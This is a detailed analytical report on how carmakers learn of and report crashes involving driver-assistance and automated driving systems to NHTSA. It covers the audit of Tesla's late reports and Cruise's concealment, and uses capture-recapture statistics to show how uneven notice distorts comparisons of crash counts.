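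| Telematics | 1 | 1 |
| An NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 | 0 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 0 | 1 |
| Ford's own testing | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 18 |

Of the 24 incidents with a known source, drivers or their representatives were the source for 16 and telematics for only two. According to the description of the later telematics incident, the driver reported the crash to Ford.

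The social media entry refers to the San Antonio crash. The driver described it on a forum for Mach-E owners that Ford's staff monitor. The day after they saw his post, Ford obtained the police report and filed its own report with NHTSA. Ford easily met the deadline once it knew of the crash, but it might have learned of the death much later if the driver had posted somewhere else or not at all.

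Even a driver who calls about a crash may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA acknowledges that its data may miss crashes for this reason if there is no other evidence from the car. The staff who take the call may also log it as a repair claim and never ask about driver assistance.

Drivers can also be honestly mistaken about whether the system was on. In EA22002, NHTSA analysed 446 Tesla crashes in depth. In 55 of them, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, inadvertently or without knowing it, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds later. If a call-centre agent asked one of these drivers whether Autopilot was on when the car crashed, the driver could answer yes or no in good faith. Under the General Order, the system counts as engaged in all 43 because it was on within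 the 30 seconds before the crash.

Mistakes can also put doubtful crashes into the data. To Vima's *Hands Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers but Carmakers Push for More*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the crash of a 2025 Ford F-150 pickup. A passenger, who was a Ford engineer, told the company that her husband had tried to switch off BlueCruise when the truck began to drift but couldn't. Ford included her account in its first report to NHTSA. It later told the agency that, according to data from the truck, the driver had turned off the cruise control before hitting a guardrail and had pressed the accelerator all the way down. A carmaker without such data would have had only the passenger's account.

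Crash reports are also a small part of what customers send. In January 2025 NHTSA moved its own investigation of BlueCruise to a more advanced stage. NHTSA's *EA25001 Open Resume* describes how the agency combined Ford's answers to its questions, General Order reports and owners' complaints about the cars under investigation and comparable Fords. The agency found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. Most of the crash reports that Ford receives concern cars that were not using BlueCruise. According to the NTSB, Ford considers about 8 to 14 percent of these reports potentially relevant to the General Order and has to investigate them further.

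Owners seem to complain to the regulator even less often. By the end of EA22002, NHTSA had identified 467 Tesla crashes it considered relevant. Its *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) attributes 259 of them to information from Tesla and 421 to General Order reports or the media, with considerable overlap. Only 12 reached the agency as owner complaints. These figures don't show how many owners contacted Tesla directly, but they suggest that a system relying on owner complaints would have missed nearly all of these crashes.

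### Fleets that the company runs itself

A company that operates its own automated vehicles has more ways of learning about a crash. The vehicle's sensors may register an impact, and remote staff can look through its cameras. A rider can contact support. If a safety operator is on board, that person's job includes reporting crashes. Depot workers can also find dents that nobody else noticed.

One source can also make up for the failure of another. If a robotaxi loses its connection during a trip, the company is expecting it somewhere and has a reason to find out what happened. The manufacturer of a privately owned car has little evidence of a crash when one stops transmitting, because the car may just be in an underground garage.

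The early data are consistent with this. By mid-May 2022, 25 companies had reported 130 crashes of vehicles with ADS. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on automated driving systems shows that the companies learned of these crashes mainly through telematics, field reports from employees and communications about testing. Customer complaints are not listed. The companies also knew more about what had happened. They reported no injuries in 108 of the crashes and serious injuries in one, whereas injury severity was missing for most Level 2 crashes.

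In May 2026 NHTSA wrote that it expects ADS manufacturers and operators to "normally monitor all crashes". It made this assumption in a paperwork estimate to explain why new ADS companies would need no extra training to comply with the General Order, and had not audited any fleet to check it. In the same estimate, NHTSA assumes that companies will have to update 9 percent of their five-day Level 2 reports but only 4 percent of their five-day ADS reports. It notes that ADS vehicles tend to have better sensors, recording and telemetry, so companies can usually describe their crashes in detail from the start.

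The assumption is reasonable for a serious robotaxi crash, which is hard to overlook when a company tracks every vehicle. It is less reliable for minor contact. A cyclist might clip a waiting robotaxi's mirror too gently for the sensors to register an impact, and a worker might find the scratch that night without knowing where it came from. The company would then have to search its recordings to learn whether the contact happened on a public road and whether the ADS was engaged. Collisions that a robotaxi contributes to without touching anyone are even harder to detect because they leave no scratch on the vehicle. Its cameras may have recorded a collision behind it, but someone would have to review the footage to find it.

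Most of these advantages come from operating the vehicle rather than from its level of automation. NHTSA wrote in June 2022 that no ADS vehicles were yet on sale to the general public. When a private owner buys a Level 3 car, the manufacturer has no depot staff to inspect it and no dispatcher expecting it. The car may have better sensors than a Level 2 car, but the manufacturer still depends on a signal from the car or a call from the owner to learn of a crash.

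## Crash information that a company holds but does not report in time

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had filed many crash reports months after the crashes. Such a delay can be lawful, because the deadline is counted from when a company receives notice of a crash, which may be long after it happens. But the company may also have had the information for months without reporting it.

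### Four dates

Whether a report is late depends on when the crash happened, when information about it reached the company, when an employee or a program recognised the crash as reportable, and when the company filed the report. Suppose a car crashes on 1 March with its Level 2 system on, and an air bag fires. The car has no connection at first, so it doesn't send its data until 4 March. The data stay on a server until 10 September, when a program recognises the crash as reportable. The company files its report on 12 September.

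| Start of the five days | Report due | Report of 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Crash (1 March) | 6 March | 190 days late |
| Arrival of the data (4 March) | 9 March | 187 days late |
| Recognition (10 September) | 15 September | On time |

The choice of start date can make a large difference to the penalty. At the current daily maximum, a company that files a report 187 days late faces a penalty of up to $5.2 million.

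Under the General Order, the reporting deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, rather than from the crash itself. Starting the deadline at the crash would reward carmakers for building cars that report their own crashes quickly, but it would also punish a company for not reporting a crash that nobody had told it about. If the deadline ran from when the company recognized the crash, a company that never looked at its data would never be late. NHTSA would also have trouble checking that date, because it would depend on the company's own account of who looked at what and when.

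A deadline that starts when data arrives gives a company a reason to sort it promptly. It also fits the order best, because the order defines notice by what a company has received. However, it puts no pressure on a company that receives no data.

Carmakers can object that they receive far more than anyone can read in five days. In January 2026, Tesla described a similar problem to NHTSA during a separate investigation that required it to find records of traffic violations. Its keyword search had returned many irrelevant records. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day, which would take about 28 days.

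This objection is weak for crash signals, because a carmaker can program its servers to look for an air bag deployment and then check whether the Level 2 system was on. That is much easier than searching for traffic violations by keyword. The objection is stronger for complaints, because customers describe crashes in their own words and an employee may have to read each one.

### NHTSA's audit of Tesla

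NHTSA opened the audit, AQ25002, on 19 August 2025, and Shepardson (2025) reported it for Reuters two days later in *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*. NHTSA describes an audit query as a standard process for reviewing compliance with legal requirements. This one began with NHTSA's own review of General Order reports, and the agency's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists no complaints to the agency as a basis for it.

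NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), which opened the audit, identified numerous Tesla reports of crashes that occurred "several months or more" before the dates of the reports. Tesla had to report most of the crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla told the agency that an issue with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the issue.

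The document lists 123 reports, and NHTSA attached the same 123 to both of its later letters to Tesla. The reports are not proven violations, because Tesla could lawfully report a crash a year after it happened if it first learned of the crash from a lawsuit filed then. If each report counts as one violation and all 123 form a single related series, Tesla would reach the $139 million maximum penalty once each report was about 41 days late.

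A company that discovers a neglected set of data may review it for weeks, recognise crashes one by one, and file all the reports together at the end. The reports on the first crashes could then be late even if the deadline ran from the day the company recognised each crash. In its second letter, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had filed reports as it reviewed the data or held them to file together.

Tesla's explanation is also ambiguous, at least in NHTSA's short summary. An issue with "data collection" could mean that cars failed to send their data, so Tesla may have had no notice of the crashes until the data arrived. Or it could mean that Tesla had the data but failed to search them, in which case it probably had notice all along.

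### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA sent its questions on 25 September 2025 in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) and reissued the letter, with changes, on 10 October. In both versions, it asked Tesla to give the date it first received notice of each of the 123 incidents and to explain the time between each crash and its report. NHTSA also asked Tesla to describe how it had identified reportable crashes since August 2021, including every change to that process.

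Several of the questions concern possible technical causes. NHTSA asked for a chronology of system outages since 12 August 2021, including failures in the flow of telematics data and in database query engines, the software that searches stored records. It also asked about communication problems in the cars' modules, because preliminary information indicated that these problems might have affected some of the reports. It limited this question to parts that were not performing as designed and excluded damage from the crash itself, such as a broken antenna.

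In the October letter, NHTSA also asked about what it called "older data". It understood that Tesla had found that some data sources meant to support its reporting "were not identifying incidents as intended", and had then begun working through the backlog. NHTSA asked Tesla to confirm that it had finished or to name the sources it still had to review.

The answers matter because these causes have different legal consequences if the deadline runs from arrival:

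| Possible cause | Where the crash information was | Did the deadline start? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty module in the car sent nothing | In the car | No, unless Tesla heard of the crash another way |
| The flow of telematics data broke down | In the car, or on its way to Tesla | Probably not until the data arrived |
| The software that searches the database failed | On Tesla's servers | Probably yes |
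| Tesla's reporting process left out a set of data | On Tesla's servers | Probably yes |
| Staff did not treat a customer's complaint as a crash report | In Tesla's customer files | Yes, if the complaint covered every criterion |

The two "probably yes" entries assume that the data showed both a serious crash and an engaged system. If Tesla had to match two sets of records to learn this, those answers are less certain.

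NHTSA also asked about the source of notice that Tesla had entered on its reports. For some of the 123, Tesla had written "Other: Internal Data Process Review". NHTSA asked what information this label referred to, what every relevant employee had done to discover the crash, and when the first employee was notified of it. The first employee can be notified long after Tesla first receives notice. By asking for both dates, NHTSA could find out how long the company had held the information before anyone acted on it.

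"Internal Data Process Review" appears to mean that a company found a crash in data it already had. If Tesla meant this, it had received the data earlier and recognised the crash during the review. But Tesla could also have used the label for a review that led it to retrieve new data from a car.

The October letter lists seven more "Other" labels for Tesla to explain. Four point to Tesla's own staff: "Employee Notification", "Employee Verbal Notification", "Engineering Review" and "Internal Engineering Review". The remaining three are "Data Privacy Request", "E-mail request for data" and "NTSB". A data privacy request is presumably a customer's request for the personal data Tesla holds. If so, Tesla may have learned of some crashes only because a customer asked for records already on its servers.

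### Crashes that Tesla may never have reported

All 123 reports eventually reached NHTSA. In September, NHTSA also asked about crashes that Tesla might never have reported. It said it had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that might be missing from the General Order reports. Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, was allegedly engaged in these crashes. NHTSA did not say who made the allegations.

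NHTSA therefore told Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that it had not reported but knew of from its complaint or warranty systems or from a system called Toolbox. For each crash, Tesla had to give details such as the vehicle identification number, the date of the claim and any lawsuit.

The October letter does not include this request. NHTSA instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, including those with allegations that Tesla's other data, such as telematics, do not support. The new question bears directly on the dispute over contradicted allegations, but a description of Tesla's process is a poor substitute for a list of crashes, which would have given NHTSA individual cases to check against the reports. Tesla could describe a sound process and still have missed crashes. NHTSA did not explain the change.

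In October, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not reported a particular crash under the General Order. The agency cited an article in *The Independent* of 8 September 2025 about the crash, which killed four people and which Tesla had blamed on a drunk driver. If the victims' families or anyone else had told Tesla that a Level 2 system was on, Tesla's belief that the driver was at fault would not excuse it from reporting. Tesla would have a better defence if nobody had made that allegation, or if the crash happened before the order took effect.

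Both letters define "notice" by reference to 49 CFR 579.4, the narrower early warning definition, under which a crash signal from a car might not qualify. Tesla could therefore try to answer the question about first notice without giving the date it received telematics data. The wording is probably boilerplate, since NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter about a different investigation, also uses it. This drafting problem may not matter much in practice, because Tesla also has to explain the whole interval between each crash and its report.

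### Tesla's response and the state of the audit

NHTSA first gave Tesla until 6 November 2025 to answer, then extended the deadline to 21 November in the reissued letter. On 21 November, Tesla sent what it called an initial response. The public part, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), answers none of NHTSA's questions and asks the agency to keep the marked parts of the response secret "in perpetuity".

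Tesla argued that publishing the response would help its competitors. It said the response contains details of which data points its vehicles capture and how they transmit them, how the company identifies and investigates incidents, and how it assesses its data sources. Tesla also warned that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand, and said some vehicle identification numbers might identify individual people.

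Some of this is reasonable, since owners have a privacy interest in those numbers and companies commonly ask for confidential treatment of technical information. But outsiders would need much of the same material to judge whether Tesla had notice months before it reported. While it stays confidential, they can see only NHTSA's summary of Tesla's explanation and cannot check whether Tesla has fixed the fault.

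Tesla had not finished responding to the audit in November. It was still preparing responses in January 2026, according to NHTSA's memo that month on the traffic-violation investigation, and they were due on 16 January. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published any findings, penalty or closing document for the audit.

### Gaps in Tesla's data on FSD crashes

Another investigation supports the idea that Tesla has had trouble finding crashes in its own data. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA opened EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million Teslas, to examine whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras and warns the driver in time. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that Tesla described "internal data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD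 engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led Tesla to under-report the crashes under investigation during parts of the period.

This is stronger evidence than the allegation in the September letter, because Tesla itself described the limitations. But the description is NHTSA's paraphrase, and the agency says only that under-reporting could have occurred. It does not say whether it means reports under the General Order or the crashes Tesla identified for the investigators. Tesla's difficulty with labels also differs from a failure to receive data. A company may know that a car crashed, but a search for FSD crashes can miss it if no consistent label shows which system was on.

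NHTSA counts nine crashes in the investigation. Seven came from General Order reports or the media, and the agency gives a General Order report number for each. One of these reports, 13781-7181, is also among the 123 in the audit. The other two crashes came from Tesla and have no report number in the document. Neither involved a recorded injury, and they may not have met any of the order's severity criteria, so the missing numbers do not establish a violation. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for a full list of FSD crashes in reduced visibility, with the General Order number of each, "if any". The answer could reveal crashes that Tesla should have reported but did not, although NHTSA would first have to exclude those too minor to require a report.

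One of the nine crashes, on 28 November 2023, killed someone. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, 212 days later.

The day after it filed the report, Tesla began developing an update to the system that detects impaired cameras. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis indicated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. General Order reports prompted NHTSA to open the first phase of its investigation in October 2024, less than four months after Tesla filed the report. An earlier report might have brought both the update and the investigation forward, but NHTSA does not claim that the report caused Tesla to start work or say when Tesla first had notice of the crash.

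### Ignorance, failure to recognise and concealment

A company that has received no information about a crash breaks no rule by not reporting it. Ford had received no information about the San Antonio crash until its staff saw the driver's forum post.

A company can also fail to recognise a crash in information it already holds. A program may search the wrong set of data, or a call-centre worker may file a complaint under repairs. The report can then be late without anyone intending it. In its letters to Tesla, NHTSA says the civil penalties apply to "failing or refusing" to perform a required act, which covers unintentional failures as well as deliberate ones.

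Concealment means that someone at the company has recognised the crash, or an important fact about it, and keeps it from NHTSA. To prove concealment, the agency would need evidence of what particular people knew and when.

A failure to recognise crashes can turn into something closer to concealment. Suppose an engineer discovers in January that the company's crash search has never covered one of its databases. Until then the gap is a mistake, but if managers know about it and leave the database unsearched until June, they are choosing not to look for crashes they have good reason to think are there. NHTSA says Tesla began reviewing its older data after it recognised the problem, but gives no date for either step. Nothing public shows that Tesla concealed a crash.

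On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise knew about the dragging by the next day but concealed it by leaving it out of its report under the General Order.

Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully, under a consent order with NHTSA in September 2024. That November, it admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

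NHTSA flagged the Tesla reports because they were filed long after the crashes. Checking Cruise's reports the same way would have revealed no problem, because Cruise's offence was unrelated to lateness.

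## How uneven notice changes the counts

The number of crashes a company reports equals the number of reportable crashes its vehicles have, multiplied by its capture rate. A company with 200 reportable crashes and a capture rate of 30 percent files 60 reports. (This assumes one report per crash and leaves aside reports of crashes that never happened.) To compare two companies, A and B, we divide one product by the other:

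reports of A ÷ reports of B = (crashes of A ÷ crashes of B) × (capture rate of A ÷ capture rate of B)

Treating the ratio of two companies' reports as the ratio of their crashes assumes that their capture rates are equal. If company A's capture rate is three times company B's, A will file three times as many reports even if both have the same number of crashes.

### From notice channels to a capture rate

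A company usually has several notice channels, and any one of them can alert it to a crash. Suppose customers tell a company about 10 percent of its reportable crashes and news stories reveal 5 percent. If the channels are independent, meaning that a crash revealed by one is neither more nor less likely to be revealed by the other, both miss 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of crashes. The capture rate is the remaining 14.5 percent, slightly less than 10 plus 5 because both channels reveal some of the same crashes.

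For any number of independent channels with chances p₁, p₂ and so on of revealing a crash:

capture rate = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

A channel may work well for some kinds of crash and not at all for others, so each kind needs its own calculation. A manufacturer with connected cars may still have a low p for telematics, because the cars may not transmit crash data, as Consumer Reports pointed out about Ford's cars.

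### Two invented firms

Firms A and B and all their numbers are invented. The contrast between the two firms resembles the one NHTSA described in 2024 between Tesla and the carmakers that rely mainly on customers' claims.

Each firm has 1,000 reportable crashes in a year, and an air bag fires in 400 of them. At both firms, customers report 10 percent of crashes, whether or not an air bag fired. Firm A also has telematics, which reveals 90 percent of the crashes in which an air bag fired and none of the others.

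Firm B learns of 40 crashes with a deployment and 60 without, so it files 100 reports. Firm A also learns of 60 crashes without a deployment. Of its 400 crashes with a deployment, customers miss 90 percent and telematics misses 10 percent, so 9 percent are missed by both. Firm A learns of the other 91 percent, or 364 crashes, and files 424 reports in total.

A appears to have 4.24 times as many crashes as B, although the two firms have the same number. A's crashes also look more severe, because an air bag fired in 86 percent of the crashes it reported and in only 40 percent of those B reported. If A's cars had half as many crashes of each kind, A would still file 212 reports, more than twice as many as B. The two firms would file equal numbers only if A's crashes fell to about 236.

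An analyst who suspected the problem might try to avoid it by comparing only some of the reports:

| What the analyst compares | Firm A | Firm B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes (unknown to the analyst) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| All reports | 424 | 100 | 4.24 |
| Reports with a deployment | 364 | 40 | 9.10 |
| Reports without a deployment | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Reports whose first source was a complaint | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |

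Restricting the comparison to the more violent crashes makes it worse, because those are the crashes that A learns about through telematics. Restricting it to crashes without a deployment gives the right answer, but only because customers of both firms report at the same rate, which the analyst cannot know.

Comparing only complaints makes A look safer than B. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, which explains the data files as of June 2025, says the source fields show only how a company first received notice. A's customers report 100 crashes, and so do B's. But telematics also revealed 36 of A's crashes. If the car's signal always arrives first, those 36 are listed under telematics, which leaves 64 under complaints.

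A source of crash information that both firms share narrows the gap. If news stories also revealed 5 percent of all crashes, A would file about 453 reports and B 145, and the ratio would fall from 4.24 to 3.1. B gains more reports because A already knows of most of the deployment crashes in the news.

Researchers have measured a similar distortion in ordinary road statistics. *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* matched three sets of records for 2008 from a road between Karachi and Hala in Pakistan. Together, the records contained 119 deaths and 1,095 injured survivors. The police recorded 22.6 percent of the deaths but only 10.6 percent of the injured survivors, while emergency departments recorded about half of each group. The police records show 23 deaths for every 100 injured survivors, while the combined records show 11. Like firm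 A's reports, the police records make the typical crash look worse than it was.

### Missing miles and missing crashes

NHTSA does not require companies reporting under the General Order to submit the number of vehicles they have made or operate, or the distance those vehicles travel, so a company may report more crashes simply because its cars drive more. Goodall (2023), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, concludes that researchers cannot calculate or compare crash rates from the agency's data without these figures.

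Crash counts lack mileage data and omit crashes that companies never learn of. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats these two gaps as different failures. It calls the first an exposure mismatch and discusses the second as a mismatch in capture, which arises when differences in telemetry and reporting produce apparent differences in performance. Supplying the mileage corrects only the exposure mismatch.

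Suppose that A and B each drive a billion miles with their Level 2 systems engaged. Both have 1,000 reportable crashes per billion miles, but the reports show 424 for A and 100 for B. The ratio is still 4.24. Now suppose A's cars drove two billion miles and had the same 1,000 crashes. Its crash rate is then half of B's, but its reported rate is 212 per billion miles, more than double B's. Dividing by miles has correctly allowed for A's extra driving and has left the difference in capture rates untouched:

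reports per mile = crashes per mile × capture rate

Mileage can come from the same incomplete source as the crashes. NHTSA notes that Tesla uses telematics both to learn of crashes and to add up its fleet's mileage. A car that never connects adds neither miles nor crashes, which has little effect on the crash rate. But if a car connects normally for years and then its antenna breaks in a crash, nearly all its miles are counted and the crash is not, which makes the rate too low.

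Tesla's own safety reports show that a published crash rate per mile can still contain counting errors. The reports were supposed to count only crashes in which an air bag or other active restraint deployed. In January 2023 the company revised its past figures, saying it had found events without a deployment, events counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. Goodall compared the old and new figures and found that the revision lowered the crash rate with Autopilot on by 3.6 percent on average, but the changes for single quarters ranged from a decrease of 10.8 percent to an increase of 12.7 percent.

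Tesla had published two rates for driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and one without them. It then replaced the two with a single rate. A combined rate should lie between its two parts, but in eight of the 11 quarters that Goodall could check, the single rate was higher than both. He thinks this is probably because Tesla reclassified crashes, but he also considers it possible that the revised rates leave out some crashes.

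Comparisons within one company's fleet have an advantage because all the cars use similar telematics and the same trigger. If the capture rate is the same with Autopilot on and off, it cancels out of the ratio of the two crash rates. Equal capture rates are a more reasonable assumption here than between two companies, but Autopilot's heavy use on freeways could make them differ, because crash speeds and cellular coverage are not the same on freeways as on other roads.

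### Changes in reporting that look like changes in safety

The same arithmetic applies when we compare a company with its own past. Suppose firm A's cars used to have a less reliable modem, so that telematics revealed 60 percent of deployment crashes. The firm would then have learned of 256 of the 400, plus the usual 60 without a deployment, and filed 316 reports. After it fits the better modem to the whole fleet, it files 424 reports, 34 percent more, although the number of crashes has not changed.

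Better reporting can also hide an improvement in safety. If A's crashes fell by 20 percent in the year it introduced the new modem, it would file 339 reports, still 7 percent more than before. If A put the modem only in its latest model, that model would appear 34 percent more dangerous than an older one with the same crash rate.

Late reports distort the counts in a different way. Suppose A has 424 reportable crashes that it knows of in each of two years, but a fault delays 100 of the first year's reports until the second. A chart by filing date shows 324 reports and then 524, an increase of 62 percent. NHTSA publishes separate months for the crash, the notice and the filing, so an analyst can sort the reports by crash date instead. This removes the increase, but only once the late reports are in. An analyst who downloaded the data at the end of the first year would have found 324 crashes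 and might have concluded that A had an unusually safe year.

In its audit of Tesla's late reports, NHTSA is also checking whether any reports of earlier crashes are still outstanding, so the totals for past years may not be final.

Britain's road statistics changed in this way when many police forces adopted new systems for recording injuries. Officers used to judge for themselves whether an injury was serious or slight. In the new systems, they select injuries from a list and software assigns the severity. According to the Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain*, early analysis suggested that the switch to two such systems added between 5 and 15 percent to the national total of serious injuries. The total rose because some casualties whom officers would once have recorded as slightly injured now counted as seriously injured,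 not because the roads had become more dangerous.

The effect also varied by police force. Recorded serious casualties rose markedly in London's Metropolitan Police area, while Durham's figures were more stable, probably because its old practice already resembled the new one. The department now publishes adjusted figures and recommends them for comparisons that mix the two methods. It can estimate the adjustment because it knows when each force switched and has records from before and after. To make a similar adjustment for carmakers, outsiders would need to know when changes such as a new crash trigger took effect and in which cars, but the General Order's public data do not include this information. The adjustment would also be harder because a carmaker that received no signal may have no record of a crash, whereas the British police already knew of the casualties they reclassified.

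### Estimating the total from two lists

Researchers can sometimes use capture-recapture, a method from ecology, to estimate how many crashes appear on no list. *A mark and recapture perspective on vaccination touchpoints* gives the standard illustration. An ecologist catches 10 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. The next day she catches 20 fish, four of them marked. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, she infers that the 10 fish she marked are about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 50.

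Firm A's crashes can be treated the same way. Telematics "marks" 360 of them. The complaint list has 100, of which 36 are also on the telematics list. Since 36 percent of the complaints have a mark, the 360 marked crashes should be about 36 percent of the total:

total = telematics list × complaint list ÷ overlap = 360 × 100 ÷ 36 = 1,000

The estimate is exactly right, even though telematics cannot detect most of the crashes. This is because customers are equally likely to report any kind of crash, so their complaints are a fair sample of all crashes. Firm B cannot use the method because it has only one list.

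Road-safety researchers use capture-recapture where official records are poor. In Malawi, *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* combined a year of police and hospital records. The police data gave 0.075 road deaths per 1,000 person-years and the hospital data 0.051, but the combined estimate was between 0.192 and 0.209. By that estimate, the police recorded fewer than two in five deaths. In Bamako, Mali, *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* estimated twice as many road victims as the police reported and four times as many as health facilities reported.

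#### When the lists are not independent

Firm A's customers may well be more likely to call after a violent crash. Suppose they report 20 percent of deployment crashes and 5 percent of the rest. The complaint list now has 80 crashes with a deployment and 30 without, 110 in all. Telematics still reveals 360 crashes, and 72 are on both lists. The formula gives 360 × 110 ÷ 72 = 550 crashes, but Firm A still has 1,000, so the estimate misses almost half.

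The independence assumption failed. Customers report 20 percent of the crashes that telematics reveals but only about 6 percent of those it misses. Neither channel affects the other, but both are more likely to reveal a severe crash. This makes the overlap large, and in the formula, a large overlap implies that the two lists together cover most of the crashes.

The problem is common. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, cite the example of cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital discharge records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that this kind of positive dependence between records often makes estimates too low in public health and demography.

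One remedy is to divide the cases into groups within which the lists are independent. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for these estimates, gives the example of hospitals whose lists may be related overall but independent once the analyst accounts for location. For firm A the obvious division is by air bag deployment. Among crashes with a deployment, the formula gives 360 × 80 ÷ 72 = 400, which is correct. Among the others it gives no estimate, because telematics never detects them, which leaves both the telematics list and the overlap empty. The analyst knows only that there were at least 30 such crashes, and no statistical refinement can recover the rest from the telematics list.

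#### A range instead of a single estimate

Another approach is to admit that the lists may be related and ask how strongly. Sun and colleagues measure this with an odds ratio. In firm A's case, it is the odds that a customer reports a crash telematics revealed, divided by the odds that a customer reports one telematics missed. A value of 1 means the lists are independent. With the lists of 360 and 110, A knows of 398 different crashes, and the total is:

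398 + 152 × odds ratio

If the two lists were independent, 152 crashes would be missing from both. A can calculate this by multiplying the 288 crashes only on the telematics list by the 38 only on the complaint list, then dividing by the 72 on both. If the analyst is confident that the odds ratio lies between 1 and 5, the total lies between 550 and 1,158. The actual odds ratio is about 4, so this range contains the true total. But the analyst can't estimate the odds ratio from the lists alone and has to justify the range from other knowledge.

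The effect depends on how strong the dependence is. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) found, in a human rights application, that slight positive dependence hardly changed the estimates. Stronger dependence did change them, though they stayed within the same order of magnitude. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) applies similar reasoning to more than two lists and also gives an interval.

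#### Applying the method to real crash reports

The public General Order data are not enough to apply even the basic formula, because they show only how a company first learned of each crash. Firm A's reports would appear as 360 from telematics and 64 from complaints, with no overlap. A company could find the overlap in its own files, and NHTSA could ask for it.

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation produced overlapping lists that illustrate the danger. Of the 467 crashes NHTSA counted, 259 came from Tesla and 421 from General Order reports or the media, so the two lists must have shared between 213 and 235, depending on how many crashes came only from two smaller sources. The formula puts the total between about 460 and 510. However, the large overlap mainly reflects the lists' common source. Tesla also files the General Order reports on its cars, so a crash that Tesla never heard of is likely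 to be missing from both lists. The estimate therefore doesn't show that NHTSA found nearly every relevant crash.

Matching errors also distort the estimate. If firm A failed to match six of the 36 crashes on both lists, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,200. In *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries*, matching nameless records by details such as date, age and gender lowered the combined count by 4 deaths and 73 injuries. If the lists are published, others can at least check the arithmetic. *PLOS One*'s *Retraction* (2026) withdrew a capture-recapture study of road casualties in Ethiopia whose estimates could not be reproduced from the police, hospital and matched figures in its own tables.

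### How wide the range for two companies can be

An analyst who cannot measure capture rates can still ask which values are plausible. Rearranging the first formula gives the ratio the analyst wants:

crashes of A ÷ crashes of B = (reports of A ÷ reports of B) × (capture rate of B ÷ capture rate of A)

In the original reports, 424 crashes came from A and 100 from B. Suppose the analyst has good reason to think that 40 percent of reportable crashes at each firm involve a deployment, that A learns of 80 to 95 percent of those through telematics, and that customers report 5 to 20 percent of all crashes. B's capture rate is then 5 to 20 percent, and A's is about 35 to 50 percent.

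If customers of the two firms could report crashes at different rates, A might have anywhere from 0.42 to 2.4 times as many crashes as B. If the analyst can assume the rates are the same, the range narrows to between 0.52 and 1.9. Both ranges include 1, so the analyst cannot tell from the reports which firm has more crashes, even though one filed more than four times as many. Most of the uncertainty comes from B. Its estimated total is 2,000 if its customers report 5 percent of crashes and 500 if they report 20 percent, while the plausible totals for A run only from about 840 to 1,200.

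A wide range can still show which manufacturer had more crashes. Suppose A had half as many crashes and filed 212 reports. On the same assumptions, including an equal rate of customer reports, A's crash total would be between 0.26 and 0.93 times B's. The analyst could conclude that A had fewer crashes than B, even though it filed more than twice as many reports.

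## Comparing companies by their reported crashes

NHTSA released its first crash counts in June 2022. *Nearly 400 car crashes in 11 months involved automated tech*, an Associated Press story published by Michigan Public, breaks down the 392 Level 2 crashes by company: 273 (70 percent) for Tesla, 90 for Honda, 10 for Subaru, and five or fewer for each of the others.

### How companies learned of the first 392 crashes

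In *Tesla accounts for most US driver-assist crashes, but there's a caveat*, Costello gives NHTSA's figures for how manufacturers learned of the crashes. Telematics was named 258 times and complaints or claims 139 times, with a few more from the police, the media and testing. The two large figures add up to 397, more than the number of crashes, because a report could name several sources and a crash could have several reports.

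NHTSA's summary does not break the sources down by company, but the totals give minimums for Tesla. Only 29 crashes belong to companies other than Tesla and Honda, and Honda said its reports were based on statements from customers. If this is true of all 90 Honda crashes, and each crash appears only once under any one source, at least 229 of the 258 telematics entries must be Tesla's. Those 229 are 84 percent of Tesla's crashes. By the same reasoning, at least 20 Tesla crashes had a complaint or claim as a source.

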